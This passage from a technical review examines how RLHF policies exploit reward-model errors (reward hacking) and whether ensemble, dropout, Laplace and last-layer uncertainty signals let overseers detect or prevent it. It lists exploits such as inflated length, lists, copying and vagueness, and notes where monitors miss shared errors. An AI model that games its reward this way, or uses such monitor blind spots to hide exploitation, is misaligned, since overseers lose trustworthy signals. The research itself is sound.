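| 7 million | PPO | 50.8 | 59.0 |
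| 1.3 billion | Best-of-N | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| 1.3 billion | PPO | 56.2 | 63.1 |

In best-of-N sampling with the larger models, averaging accounts for almost all of the gain. Under PPO, penalising disagreement adds seven or eight points, and averaging alone achieves almost nothing with the smallest models. This is good evidence that the penalty can improve a policy.

The evidence that disagreement identifies exploitation is weaker. Coste and colleagues tracked the variance among ensemble members during PPO. When they optimised the mean score, the variance rose almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones, a clear change to an overseer watching the average. But the published curves average over all outputs, so they don't show whether the outputs with the highest variance were the exploited ones. The noisy-label ensemble also started with a much higher variance, so an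 alarm threshold tuned on one ensemble could fail on another.

With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, the variance rose by only about 20% in the noisy case. One would expect a small rise from any policy trained to keep the variance low. It does not show that the remaining outputs were free of exploitation, since the policy would also keep any exploit to which the ensemble members gave similar rewards.

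The printed samples suggest that the variance penalty reduced repetition but did not prevent factual errors. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy optimised against a single reward model named the right one, then repeated many times that it was a major hub. The variance-penalised policy gave a shorter answer without the repetition, but wrongly placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city. The policy may have been too small to have learned the distance, and the reward models were probably too small to detect the error.

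Performance on held-out comparisons did not predict which reward models a policy could exploit. Among the five 44-million-parameter models trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss was not overoptimised, while some with lower losses were.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether an ensemble works better when its members differ more. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model for each task, producing 25 per task and size. Some five-member ensembles combined models with different pretraining seeds, and others combined models that shared a pretraining seed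 and differed only in fine-tuning.

Two of the tasks, writing summaries of Reddit posts and replying as an assistant, used human comparisons instead of labels from a gold model. In the third task, the policy learned to write news summaries that were factually consistent with the article.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data, but they often chose different responses in best-of-N sampling. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, they chose the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% if they did not.

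Reward models share more of each other's errors when they have the same pretraining seed. When one model chose the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose by 2.21 points. Models with the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning seeds scored the chosen summaries 1.96 points above ordinary ones, which is 11% less than the apparent gain. Models with different pretraining seeds scored them 1.68 points above, which is 24% less. Some of the remaining gain was real. A model that shared the pretraining seed revealed less than half as much of the overestimate as one that did not.

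The policies differed accordingly. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated them with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same human comparisons. In best-of-64 summarisation with the largest reward models, the selected summary beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% with an ensemble of pretraining seeds. Reinforcement learning, which moves the policy further, produced larger gaps. This table gives the evaluator's reward for policies trained on the mean score, with a stronger and a weaker KL penalty:

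| Reward model | Reddit summaries, stronger penalty | Reddit summaries, weaker penalty | Assistant replies, stronger penalty | Assistant replies, weaker penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 1.66 | 1.56 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 1.85 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

The summary columns are for reward models with 770 million parameters, and the reply columns are for those with 220 million. Weakening the penalty lets the policy move further from its starting point. On summaries, this helped only when the ensemble's members had different pretraining seeds. On replies, it hurt in every case, though far less with different pretraining seeds.

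These gains came from averaging the members' scores. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the members' standard deviation from the mean score. In best-of-64 summarisation with the largest models, this changed the win rate for pretraining-seed ensembles from 90.0% to 89.5%. For assistant replies with the weaker KL penalty, it raised the reward with fine-tuning-seed ensembles from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered it with pretraining-seed ensembles from 1.22 to 0.64.

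This conflicts with Coste and colleagues' PPO results. The labels may explain the difference. Random label flips and limited data cause errors that vary between ensemble members, which a disagreement penalty can catch, but human comparisons also contain systematic preferences that every member learns. The reward models and the size of the penalty also differed, so this explanation is a guess.

The larger T5 evaluator may have scored the policies too highly, because it was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble members. The policies were therefore also evaluated with PaLM 2, a separate language model not trained on those comparisons. Ensembles still did better than single models, but the PaLM 2 evaluation showed more cases in which further optimisation made the policy worse.

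### Exploits that ensembles did not prevent

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the policies' outputs that ensembles had not prevented. They found five, all with ensembles of different pretraining seeds:

| Task | Exploited feature | What happened during training |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant replies | List format | Rose to about 50% of replies, from about 8% in the human comparison data |
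| Reddit summaries | Length | Doubled |
| Reddit summaries | Copying | The longest passage shared with the post doubled |
| Factual news summaries | Brevity | Length fell rapidly |
| Factual news summaries | Vagueness | The share of summaries containing numbers fell rapidly |

The last two are easy to understand, because a summary that says less contains fewer claims that could be wrong. Length and copying exaggerate slight preferences in the human data, where preferred summaries were a little longer and copied a little more than rejected ones. Lists are harder to explain, because they made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies, so the comparisons show no general preference for them. Different pretraining seeds did not remove the error, so it presumably came from something the members still shared, such as the network type, the source of the pretraining text or the comparisons.

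The figures show how often certain features appeared in the outputs, not how much the members disagreed about those outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues infer that the members agreed, because policies trained on individual members developed the same habits as the policy trained on the ensemble. The inference is strongest for the news summaries, where this happened with every member. For lists, they report a rate near 50% for only three of the five members. The ensemble's reward was the mean score, so three members that overrated lists could have outweighed two that did not. In that case, a disagreement penalty might have helped.

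They suggest that optimisation pushes outputs far from the training data, into regions where all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong direction. An ensemble's uncertainty can be high for close comparisons and low for such outputs. They add that MC dropout may fail in the same way, but they did not test this.

### What this suggests about dropout

These results are only indirect evidence about dropout. Models with different pretraining seeds share their architecture and the source of their data. Models with different fine-tuning seeds also share their starting weights, and they were worse at detecting each other's overestimates. Dropout passes share one set of trained weights, and so everything the model learned in that training run. If this pattern continues, dropout passes should detect even less than models with different fine-tuning seeds, and they should also miss the exploits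 that models with different pretraining seeds missed.

Raising the dropout rate would not solve this, since it also increases the spread of scores on familiar responses. Dropout in the deeper layers could in principle still detect exploits that ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds miss, because it directly disrupts internal features that fine-tuning may barely change.

Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models were well suited to a direct test. For the two tasks with human comparisons, they trained the reward models with a dropout rate of 0.05, so the networks had learned to work with some units missing. They could therefore have scored the list-format replies several times with dropout on, without further training. They have released the pretrained models, so other researchers could fine-tune them in the same way and run the comparison.

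### Cheaper ensembles

Five complete reward models need five times the memory of one, and during PPO they share the hardware with the policy, the reference model and the value model. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that they could not run PPO with three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models. They tested two designs that need less memory, one with separate scoring heads on a shared language model and one that also gives each ensemble member its own LoRA adapter.

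The costs for five scores from a 7-billion-parameter model are roughly as follows:

| Method | Parameters in memory | Passes through the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward models | 35 billion | 5 |
| LoRA adapters | 7.09 billion | 5 |
| Shared language model, separate heads | 7.00 billion | 1 |
| MC dropout in all layers | 7 billion | 5 |

The LoRA figure assumes that the five adapters together contain 1.25% as many parameters as the language model. LoRA saves memory but little scoring time, because each adapter changes the internal features and so needs its own pass. MC dropout takes about as much compute at scoring time as a LoRA ensemble, but it needs no extra adapters or training. Restricting dropout to the last few layers would reduce this compute, since all the passes could reuse the output of the earlier layers.

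Zhang and colleagues compared policies by win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge. Ensembles of three reward models did better than single ones in both best-of-N sampling and PPO. After PPO, the policy trained with LoRA members averaged 4.35 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and the policy trained with a shared language model and separate heads averaged 4.20. The uncertainties were 0.12 and 0.10, so the LoRA ensemble may not be better. Subtracting a multiple of the members' standard deviation from their mean gave about the same results as the mean alone, so here too averaging helped and penalizing disagreement added little.

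In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a summarisation policy against a five-member LoRA ensemble and measured the members' disagreement as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point increased. Disagreement rose steeply between KL divergences of 0 and 50, where many samples still had high gold rewards. Overoptimisation came later, between roughly 50 and 100. An alarm based on this ensemble's disagreement would have responded to the policy's early, useful changes, which would then have been hard to distinguish from exploitation.

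To make the members differ more, Zhai and colleagues added a term to the reward model's training loss. This term increases the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of a matrix formed by stacking one weight matrix from each adapter. For matrices of a given overall size, the norm is larger when the adapters' rows point in different directions. Disagreement among the new members rose more gradually and kept rising as the policy became overoptimised. This is some of the best evidence that disagreement can increase with exploitation, though it concerns averages at each stage of training, not individual outputs.

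Greater diversity alone did not protect the policy. When Zhai and colleagues optimised the mean score of the diverse ensemble, the gold reward still fell significantly. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean as a penalty eliminated the fall across four random seeds. Both methods used the same ensemble, so the improvement came from the penalty rather than averaging. Zhai and colleagues caution that the penalty may discourage all unfamiliar outputs, good or bad, which would improve the policy whenever most of them are bad.

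Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, trained a reward model with eight parallel sub-networks in each expanded layer, then merged their weights into one network of ordinary size. In PPO with a language model of 1.1 billion parameters, the merged model generally led to higher gold rewards than four-member ensembles using the mean, worst-case or variance-penalised score. Scoring took no more compute than with a single model. Because the merged network gives only one score per output, it can make exploitation harder but cannot flag exploited outputs through disagreement. It did not stop exploitation entirely, as the gold reward still declined after its peak.

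The baselines in that comparison were weak. On one set of human comparisons about helpfulness, the ordinary reward model chose the preferred response 44.6% of the time, worse than chance. A stronger ensemble might have done better.

### Disagreement as the search grows

Afrin and Shihab, whose theorem explains why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error, also measured errors in publicly available reward models. They built ensembles from five of these models, which came from three model families. In one audit, small language models generated up to 32 responses per prompt, and a held-out reward model supplied the gold reward. Combining four reward models reduced error only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would have. If the error variances are equal, the average correlation between the models' errors is about 0.56. The true correlation could be lower, since noise in the gold reward looks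 the same as shared error.

As the ensemble grew from one model to four, the overestimate of the selected response fell from 1.19 to 0.80 with one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with the other. The quality lost by not selecting the best available response fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45, so more accurate scores led to only slightly better choices.

A second audit used school mathematics problems, where an exact answer check could replace the gold reward. At least one of the 32 generated answers was correct in 44 of the 120 test problems. The mean score of all five reward models selected a correct answer in 12 problems, and the best single model did so in 9. A score that penalised disagreement did so in 13, but the confidence interval for its difference from the mean score includes zero. The five-model ensemble raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points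 (interval 0.3 to 5.8) compared with a single model, averaged over every choice of that model.

Afrin and Shihab also tested disagreement as a way to choose training data. They compared policies trained on the prompts where the reward models disagreed most with policies trained on random prompts. With three training runs per method, the difference in a held-out score was 0.023, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.069. This estimate is too imprecise to show whether choosing prompts by disagreement helps.

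They compared two held-out reward models from different families as gold rewards and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. This is a problem for the whole experimental design, because an experiment on open-ended prompts could reach different conclusions about exploitation depending on which model served as gold.

As the number of candidates increased from 2 to 32, the largest error among them rose from 0.17 to 1.02 for an ensemble of two. The paper's tables don't show how disagreement changed over the same range, but its equations imply what would happen in a simple case. If the errors are normally distributed, with equal variances and equal correlations between members, each member's deviation from the ensemble mean is statistically independent of that mean. Selecting the response with the highest mean score therefore does not change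 the expected disagreement, whether there are two candidates or 60,000, so an overseer who monitors disagreement would not notice that the selected response's error keeps growing.

Disagreement did rise in the reinforcement learning experiments, because training also moved the policy towards unfamiliar text.

When responses are selected with only one member's score, the other members tend to give them lower scores, as Eisenstein and colleagues found, because they do not share all of that member's errors. A developer could therefore optimise against one reward model and keep others out of training as monitors. Dropout passes cannot replace those monitors, because on average they share the errors of the score that the policy exploits.

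## Experiments with Bayesian and last-layer methods

Laplace approximations and related methods can also estimate a single reward model's uncertainty with dropout switched off. They use the trained weights, one ordinary forward pass and usually the training data, so the score stays reproducible. If these methods flag exploited outputs well, an overseer loses little by leaving dropout off.

### A distribution over the adapter weights

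Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied Laplace-LoRA to reward models. This is the Laplace method over all the adapters from the same group's question-answering tests, so the uncertainty covers weights throughout the network and not only those in the last layer. The variance of a score is

Λ(x, y) = gᵀ Σ g,

where Σ is the covariance of the adapter weights and g is the gradient of the score, which measures how much the score would change if each adapter weight changed slightly. If the only uncertain weights were those of the scoring head, g would be the response's embedding (the feature vector that the head reads), and the formula would reduce to the last-layer one.

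Yang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, based on either the standard deviation (k√Λ) or the variance (kΛ), where k sets the penalty's strength. The two penalties gave similar results at moderate values of k, but large values worsened results more with the standard-deviation penalty. A likely reason is that it lowers the scores of familiar responses more. With k = 10, a response with a variance of 0.01 loses 1 point under the standard-deviation penalty and 0.1 points under the variance penalty, while a response with a variance of 1 loses 10 points under both.

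The experiment followed the best-of-N design of Coste and colleagues, with a 70-million-parameter reward model whose adapters had a dropout rate of zero. With the ordinary point-estimate score, the gold reward started to fall at very large N. Subtracting the uncertainty from the score improved the gold reward considerably, especially at large N. Yang and colleagues also report gains over ensembles, and further gains from combining the two approaches. They plot these results as curves but do not give numbers for the size of the gains.

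In one printed example of extreme optimisation, the policy was asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. It named no company and repeated variations on "ensure integrity and quality" for most of its answer. The reward model scored the response 7.1, and the gold model −0.9. Text this repetitive should be among the easier exploits to detect.

Yang and colleagues report that the benefit also holds in reinforcement learning, where Laplace-LoRA achieved the highest gold reward without a KL penalty. Their reward model was very small, however, and a larger one might gain less.

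Cercola and colleagues used their last-layer Laplace variance for the opposite purpose, to seek out uncertain candidates and learn more about them. Their method picks a strong candidate and then a rival for a person to compare it with. The rival is either another strong candidate or the one whose chance of winning is most uncertain. They tested mixtures of these two rules on a standard two-dimensional optimisation problem whose true values are known. Over 38 runs, an equal mixture needed the fewest comparisons, fewer than choosing strong rivals alone. The variance was therefore useful for choosing what to label, at least on a simple problem with no text for the optimiser to exploit.

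### Uncertainty from the final embedding

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, tested a last-layer method in reinforcement learning. They call the training procedure AdvPO. Its uncertainty for a response with final embedding z is

U = b √(zᵀ M⁻¹ z), with M = λI + Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ,

where the sum runs over every preferred and rejected response in the reward model's training data. A response whose embedding resembles many of these gets a small U.

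Calculating U takes little compute. M⁻¹ does not change during training, so the developer computes it once. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, z has 4,096 entries and M⁻¹ has about 17 million, so calculating U for a whole response takes roughly 0.25% of the arithmetic needed to pass one token through the model.

Zhang and colleagues assume an infinitely wide network and derive U as a bound, up to a constant, on the reward model's error. The theory does not give a usable value for b, so they tuned b² over 1, 5, 10 and 15.

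M also differs from the matrix in the Laplace approximation, which sums the differences between the two responses in each comparison. Suppose raters compared long responses with each other and short responses with each other, but never a long one with a short one. M would include many long responses, so a new long response would get a small U. But the comparisons would provide no information about the value of length, because changing the weight on length would change no predicted preference, and the Laplace variance would stay high in that direction. U therefore measures whether a response resembles those in the data, which is not quite the same as whether the data determined its score.

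### Whether the uncertainty tracks the gap

To test U, Zhang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on labels from 13-billion-parameter gold models, with 30% of the labels deliberately wrong. They ran PPO for 1,500 steps with no KL penalty and saved samples every ten steps. The two tasks were replying as an assistant and summarising Reddit posts.

On both tasks, U rose as the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries, where the models' disagreement did not rise steadily with the gap. Using five such models did not help. These ensembles roughly matched the single model in total size. Zhang and colleagues also ran an ensemble of three 7-billion-parameter models, but the claimed advantage does not extend to it.

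They also fitted a Gaussian process, another Bayesian method, to the embeddings of 2,000 training responses. It worked about as well as U on assistant replies. On summaries, however, its uncertainty rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the reward model and the gold model still agreed, which would have given an overseer relying on it a false alarm.

This is direct evidence that a last-layer signal can rise as exploitation develops. But the samples came from whole training runs, and both U and the gap tend to grow during training. A measure of how far the policy had moved might show much the same relation to the gap. A stricter test would compare responses from the same training step and check whether those with the highest U were the most overrated.

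### One adversary for all the responses

Most ensemble experiments subtract a penalty from each response's reward separately. AdvPO instead uses one worst-case set of scoring-head weights for the whole policy. These are the weights w that give the policy the lowest reward relative to a set of reference responses, while staying within a set distance of the trained weights ŵ, as measured by M.

Let v be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus that of the references. The policy's average lead over the references is wᵀv, and its lowest possible value is

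ŵᵀv − b √(vᵀ M⁻¹ v).

The policy maximises this quantity, minus the usual KL penalty. In practice, each response's reward falls by b zᵀM⁻¹v / √(vᵀM⁻¹v), so this reduction depends on how far the response lies in the direction the policy as a whole has drifted.

Suppose half the policy's responses have one unit more of an untested feature than the references and half have one unit less. Penalising each response separately would lower the reward of both halves, but AdvPO would penalise neither because their average still matches that of the references. Zhang and colleagues prove that their objective is never more pessimistic than separate penalties, and they argue that too much pessimism prevents the policy from improving.

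The adjustment that AdvPO makes to the reward is of limited use for detecting exploitation. It gives no penalty to a response that is unfamiliar in some direction other than the average drift, and it gives a bonus to one that lies opposite to the drift. An overseer who wants to flag individual outputs would need U itself.

### AdvPO against ensembles

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on human comparisons and tested the resulting policies on 200 assistant prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each pair of responses twice, in both orders, and three people decided the cases where its two verdicts conflicted or it rated the pair a tie. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for AdvPO.

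| Opponent | Assistant replies | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| PPO with U subtracted from each reward | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 |
| Ensemble of five LoRA adapters | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19.0 | 84 / 0 / 16 |
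| AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

AdvPO won every comparison, but much of its success on summaries came from the reference responses. It led ordinary PPO by 57 points and PPO with the same references by 16, with a standard error of about 10 for the latter. It also led its own version without references by 57 points.

The simpler method, subtracting U from each reward, better isolates the effect of the uncertainty estimate. It beat ordinary PPO by 20 points on summaries and by 6.5 on assistant replies, where the standard error is about 5.5. It beat the ensemble of 3-billion-parameter models by 38 and 8.5 points, but the ensemble's policies were also trained with smaller reward models, which may have been less accurate to begin with.

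The rule for choosing the final model may also have helped AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, which could favour an overoptimised one. For AdvPO, they required a high reward without a continuous rise in uncertainty. Some of AdvPO's lead may therefore come from using U as a stopping signal, which would not require changing the reward.

### Later tests in reinforcement learning

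Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reran AdvPO, BSPO and an ensemble with a variance penalty, and compared them with their own method, SignCert-PO. All the methods used or were compared with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO in which a response's advantage is its score minus the average score of its group. The table shows the percentage of the final policy's responses that a gold model preferred to a human-written reference. Several of the figures come from a single training run.

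| Task and model | Before RL | Dr. GRPO | Ensemble | AdvPO | BSPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 47.0 | 40.4 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 58.1 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 69.1 | 50.0 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 90.0 | 63.1 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 36.0 | 31.3 | 48.6 |
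| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 43.8 | 50.8 |

AdvPO clearly beat the ensemble in three of the four summarisation settings and was close to it in the others. Compared with Dr. GRPO, it more than doubled the win rate in one setting, lowered it by nearly nine points in another and made no difference in a third. On instruction following, the AdvPO policies ended up about as good as they had been before reinforcement learning. Last-layer uncertainty prevented some of the damage there but brought no real improvement. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by its gold win rate, which a developer would not normally have.

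AdvPO also trained more slowly than Dr. GRPO, even though its uncertainty formula takes little compute. A training step took 10.9 seconds with Pythia 1B and 16.3 seconds with Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is 45% and 53% longer. Ono and colleagues attribute the extra time to AdvPO's modified optimisation procedure. The ensemble took about as long as Dr. GRPO because its three members were smaller models. AdvPO also needs the reward model's training data to build M, and a developer using someone else's reward model may not have that data.

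SignCert-PO avoids both costs by asking how much the scoring head would have to change before a response's advantage changed sign. If h is the response's embedding and h̄ is its group's average, the advantage is A = wᵀ(h − h̄). Changing the weights by a distance τ can change A by at most τ‖h − h̄‖, so the smallest change that reverses its sign is

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. For example, two responses might both have an advantage of 1 but lie at distances of 2 and 10 from the group's average embedding. Their values of Δ are then 0.5 and 0.1, so with ε = 0.2 the multipliers are 0.6 and −1. Training still makes the first response more likely, but makes the second less likely.

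SignCert-PO added almost no time per step and gave the highest win rate in five of the six settings. It also kept the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses at around 60%, while under Dr. GRPO it fell towards 50%. At a very small KL penalty, however, the gold reward collapsed with SignCert-PO as well.

Δ contains no information about the training data. It equals the length of w times the absolute cosine of the angle between w and h − h̄, so it is largest when a response differs from its group in exactly the direction the head rewards. A policy that finds an exploit in that direction would get full credit for it, and Δ would mark the response as one of the most reliable in the group.

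Pan and colleagues also built their reward model's uncertainty estimates into GRPO, but they used quantile predictions for each response rather than a distribution over the last layer.

### A learned novelty signal for best-of-N sampling

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, replaced the matrix with a second network. Their idea reverses a technique for exploration in reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for reaching states that a predictor handles badly. They call their version caution, because it penalises such cases:

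1. Freeze the reward model and take the internal features after its tenth layer as a target.
2. Have the policy answer a set of ordinary prompts, and train a smaller predictor network to reproduce the target features for those answers.
3. For each new response, subtract a multiple of the squared prediction error from the reward model's score.

The predictor needs no human labels. Yu and colleagues trained it for five epochs on at most 5,000 answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. Scoring a response takes two passes besides the reward model's own, one through the predictor and one through the target layers. They can run in parallel, and together they take about as much computation as the score itself.

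The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and exact answers served as the gold reward. The table shows percent accuracy at the best N and at N = 512 for GSM8K and two harder sets that the predictor had not seen.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Prediction error alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
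| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K, but choosing the most typical response, without the reward model, worked almost as well there and better on the two harder sets. The reward model's scores were unreliable on those problems, so almost any method that relied on them less would have helped.

Part of the gain also comes from format. The prompt asked for the final answer after a particular marker, and Yu and colleagues say that the penalty filters out responses that ignore this instruction. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also lacked the marker, so the example does not show that the predictor would catch a wrong answer in the right format.

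The predictor learns what is typical of the policy, not what the reward model saw in training. In best-of-N sampling the policy stays fixed, so one can stand in for the other. In reinforcement learning the policy would move away from the responses the predictor was trained on, and the predictor's error would rise whether the changes were good or bad.

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution helps in a simplified case where responses are normally distributed and the score is linear in their features. They assume that true quality depends only on the familiar directions and that the reward model is exactly right in those directions, so the proof doesn't cover errors there. If the false part of the score varies as much as true quality, ordinary best-of-N sampling achieves 71% of the best possible result. With caution, the share approaches 100% as N grows.

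### What the embedding leaves out

The main weakness of a last-layer method is that it estimates uncertainty from the embedding alone. An exploit with the same embedding as a good, familiar response therefore gets the same high score and is not flagged as uncertain.

This could happen because preference training also changes the features. The reward model has to keep whatever helps predict the raters' choices and can discard the rest. If confident wording predicted those choices and factual accuracy rarely did, the features of a confident false answer could end up close to those of a confident true one.

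Zhang and colleagues argue that large language models already have general features, so most of the error comes from the scoring head. They cite research in which retraining only the last layer greatly reduced a network's reliance on misleading features. The embedding still contained the useful information in those cases, but it may not for whatever a policy finds during optimisation. Zhang and colleagues list the restriction to the last layer as a limitation and suggest also using intermediate layers.

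Ono and colleagues calculated Δ from the scoring head, then randomly changed all of the reward model's weights and recorded how often each advantage kept its sign. The rank correlation between Δ and this frequency was 0.72 and stayed stable during training. It was 0.67 when they disturbed the input embeddings instead. The head therefore reflects much of the whole network's sensitivity, though far from all of it. However, an exploit that depends on a missing feature could survive all of these random disturbances. Testing for such exploits would require responses that people have confirmed to be overrated, sorted by how closely their embeddings match those of good training responses.

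Yu and colleagues' results also show how much a novelty signal depends on its features. When the predictor learned to match a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model, accuracy at N = 512 was at most 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for caution at the same penalty strength. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features more accurately but gave worse final results (78.4% to 80.2%) than smaller ones (81.3% to 82.2%). Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor can learn to reproduce the features of unfamiliar responses too, which removes the signal.

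Unlike last-layer methods, Laplace-LoRA can assign different variances to two responses with the same final embedding, because the gradient for an adapter in an early layer depends on that layer's activations. It would still miss errors that come from the frozen base model, because it treats that model's weights as certain.

Another approach examines the text token by token. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced BSPO, which trains the reward model both to score its training responses and to predict each next token in them. A response counts as unsupported if it contains a token to which the model assigns near-zero probability given the preceding text. BSPO then lowers the estimated value of choosing such tokens. The extra output adds little computation to scoring.

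Dai and colleagues paired responses from their training runs with the starting policy's responses. The reward model's choices agreed with a gold model's on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. The number of unsupported tokens rose sharply as ordinary methods overoptimised. Unsupported responses became more common later in training, so some of the difference in accuracy may reflect how long the policy had been optimising. Exploits written in ordinary language, such as OpenAI's goblin metaphors, could also pass a check for unsupported tokens if each word is plausible after the one before it.

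## Experiments that use dropout in the reward

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* why leaving dropout on while the reward model scores responses does not by itself prevent reward exploitation. A developer might try this hoping that a score that changes on every pass would give the policy nothing stable to exploit.

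### A random reward has a fixed average

Jena and colleagues work on text-to-image models. Developers can fine-tune these models by following the gradient of a reward model's score, but the images tend to lose variety as the score rises. Earlier researchers had tried dropout rates above 0.95 in the reward model, but the images still lost variety.

The explanation is short. Let r(x, m) be the score of an output x when dropout uses the mask m. Dropout draws the mask independently of the output, so

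E over x and m of r(x, m) = E over x of r̄(x),

where r̄(x) is the average of r(x, m) over all masks. The function r̄ is fixed. A policy that maximises the random reward therefore maximises r̄, and it can exploit the errors in r̄ like those in any other reward.

Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean that the policy collapses onto the highest-scoring outputs. They prove that this happens to any policy that is free to maximise an expected reward, so even a perfect reward would cause it. The averaging step doesn't depend on this definition, so it also applies to a policy that exploits errors in the reward.

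Dropout could still help in other ways. In a non-linear network, r̄ could have smaller errors than the evaluation-mode score. A developer could also use the spread of the scores, for example by subtracting it from the mean. That gives another fixed function, but a policy might find fewer exploits in it. The argument also depends on training following the expected reward itself, but GRPO first rescales the rewards in each group.

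### Averaging several passes

*PIRA* (Xue, 2025) tested averaging as part of a larger set of changes to a reward model. It uses six grading instructions, for instance to judge whether the answer fulfils the user's intent, and places each in turn before the prompt and response. For each instruction, the language model runs once without dropout, and the scoring head then runs 12 times with dropout rates drawn at random between 0.1 and 0.4. The reward is the mean of all these scores, and PIRA does not use their spread.

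Xue trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with PPO and a very small KL penalty, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. The gold reward rose and then declined with an ordinary reward model, but kept improving with PIRA.

Dropout probably accounts for little of the improvement. On held-out comparisons, the grading instruction alone raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 64.3% to 73.0%. Averaging over four instructions raised it to 73.9%, and adding four dropout passes through the head raised it to 75.1%. This 1.2-point gain is about as large as the reported standard deviations, and no PPO run tested the dropout passes alone.

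Xue also tested Thomas, an earlier method that averages four complete passes at a dropout rate of 0.25. On each of four language models, its average accuracy was within half a point of the ordinary reward model's. Xue then added PIRA's instructions to Thomas and used the result as a second baseline for PPO. Xue reports that the gold reward first rose and then fell in the baseline runs, including this one. We would expect this from the averaging argument if the average has much the same errors as the ordinary score.

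### Equally good answers with different scores

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, use the spread itself to try to correct what they call oversensitivity, the tendency of reward models to give different scores to equally good responses. In one example, the prompt was to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 gave the answer Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, a score of −1.3. It gave Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3, below the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who won nothing that year.

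Such differences matter because they depend on features of the text, so a policy can learn to produce the favoured features without improving its answers.

Viswanathan and colleagues measure two properties of a reward model, treating score gaps no larger than a tolerance ε as ties:

- Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two responses scores higher by more than ε.
- Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other.

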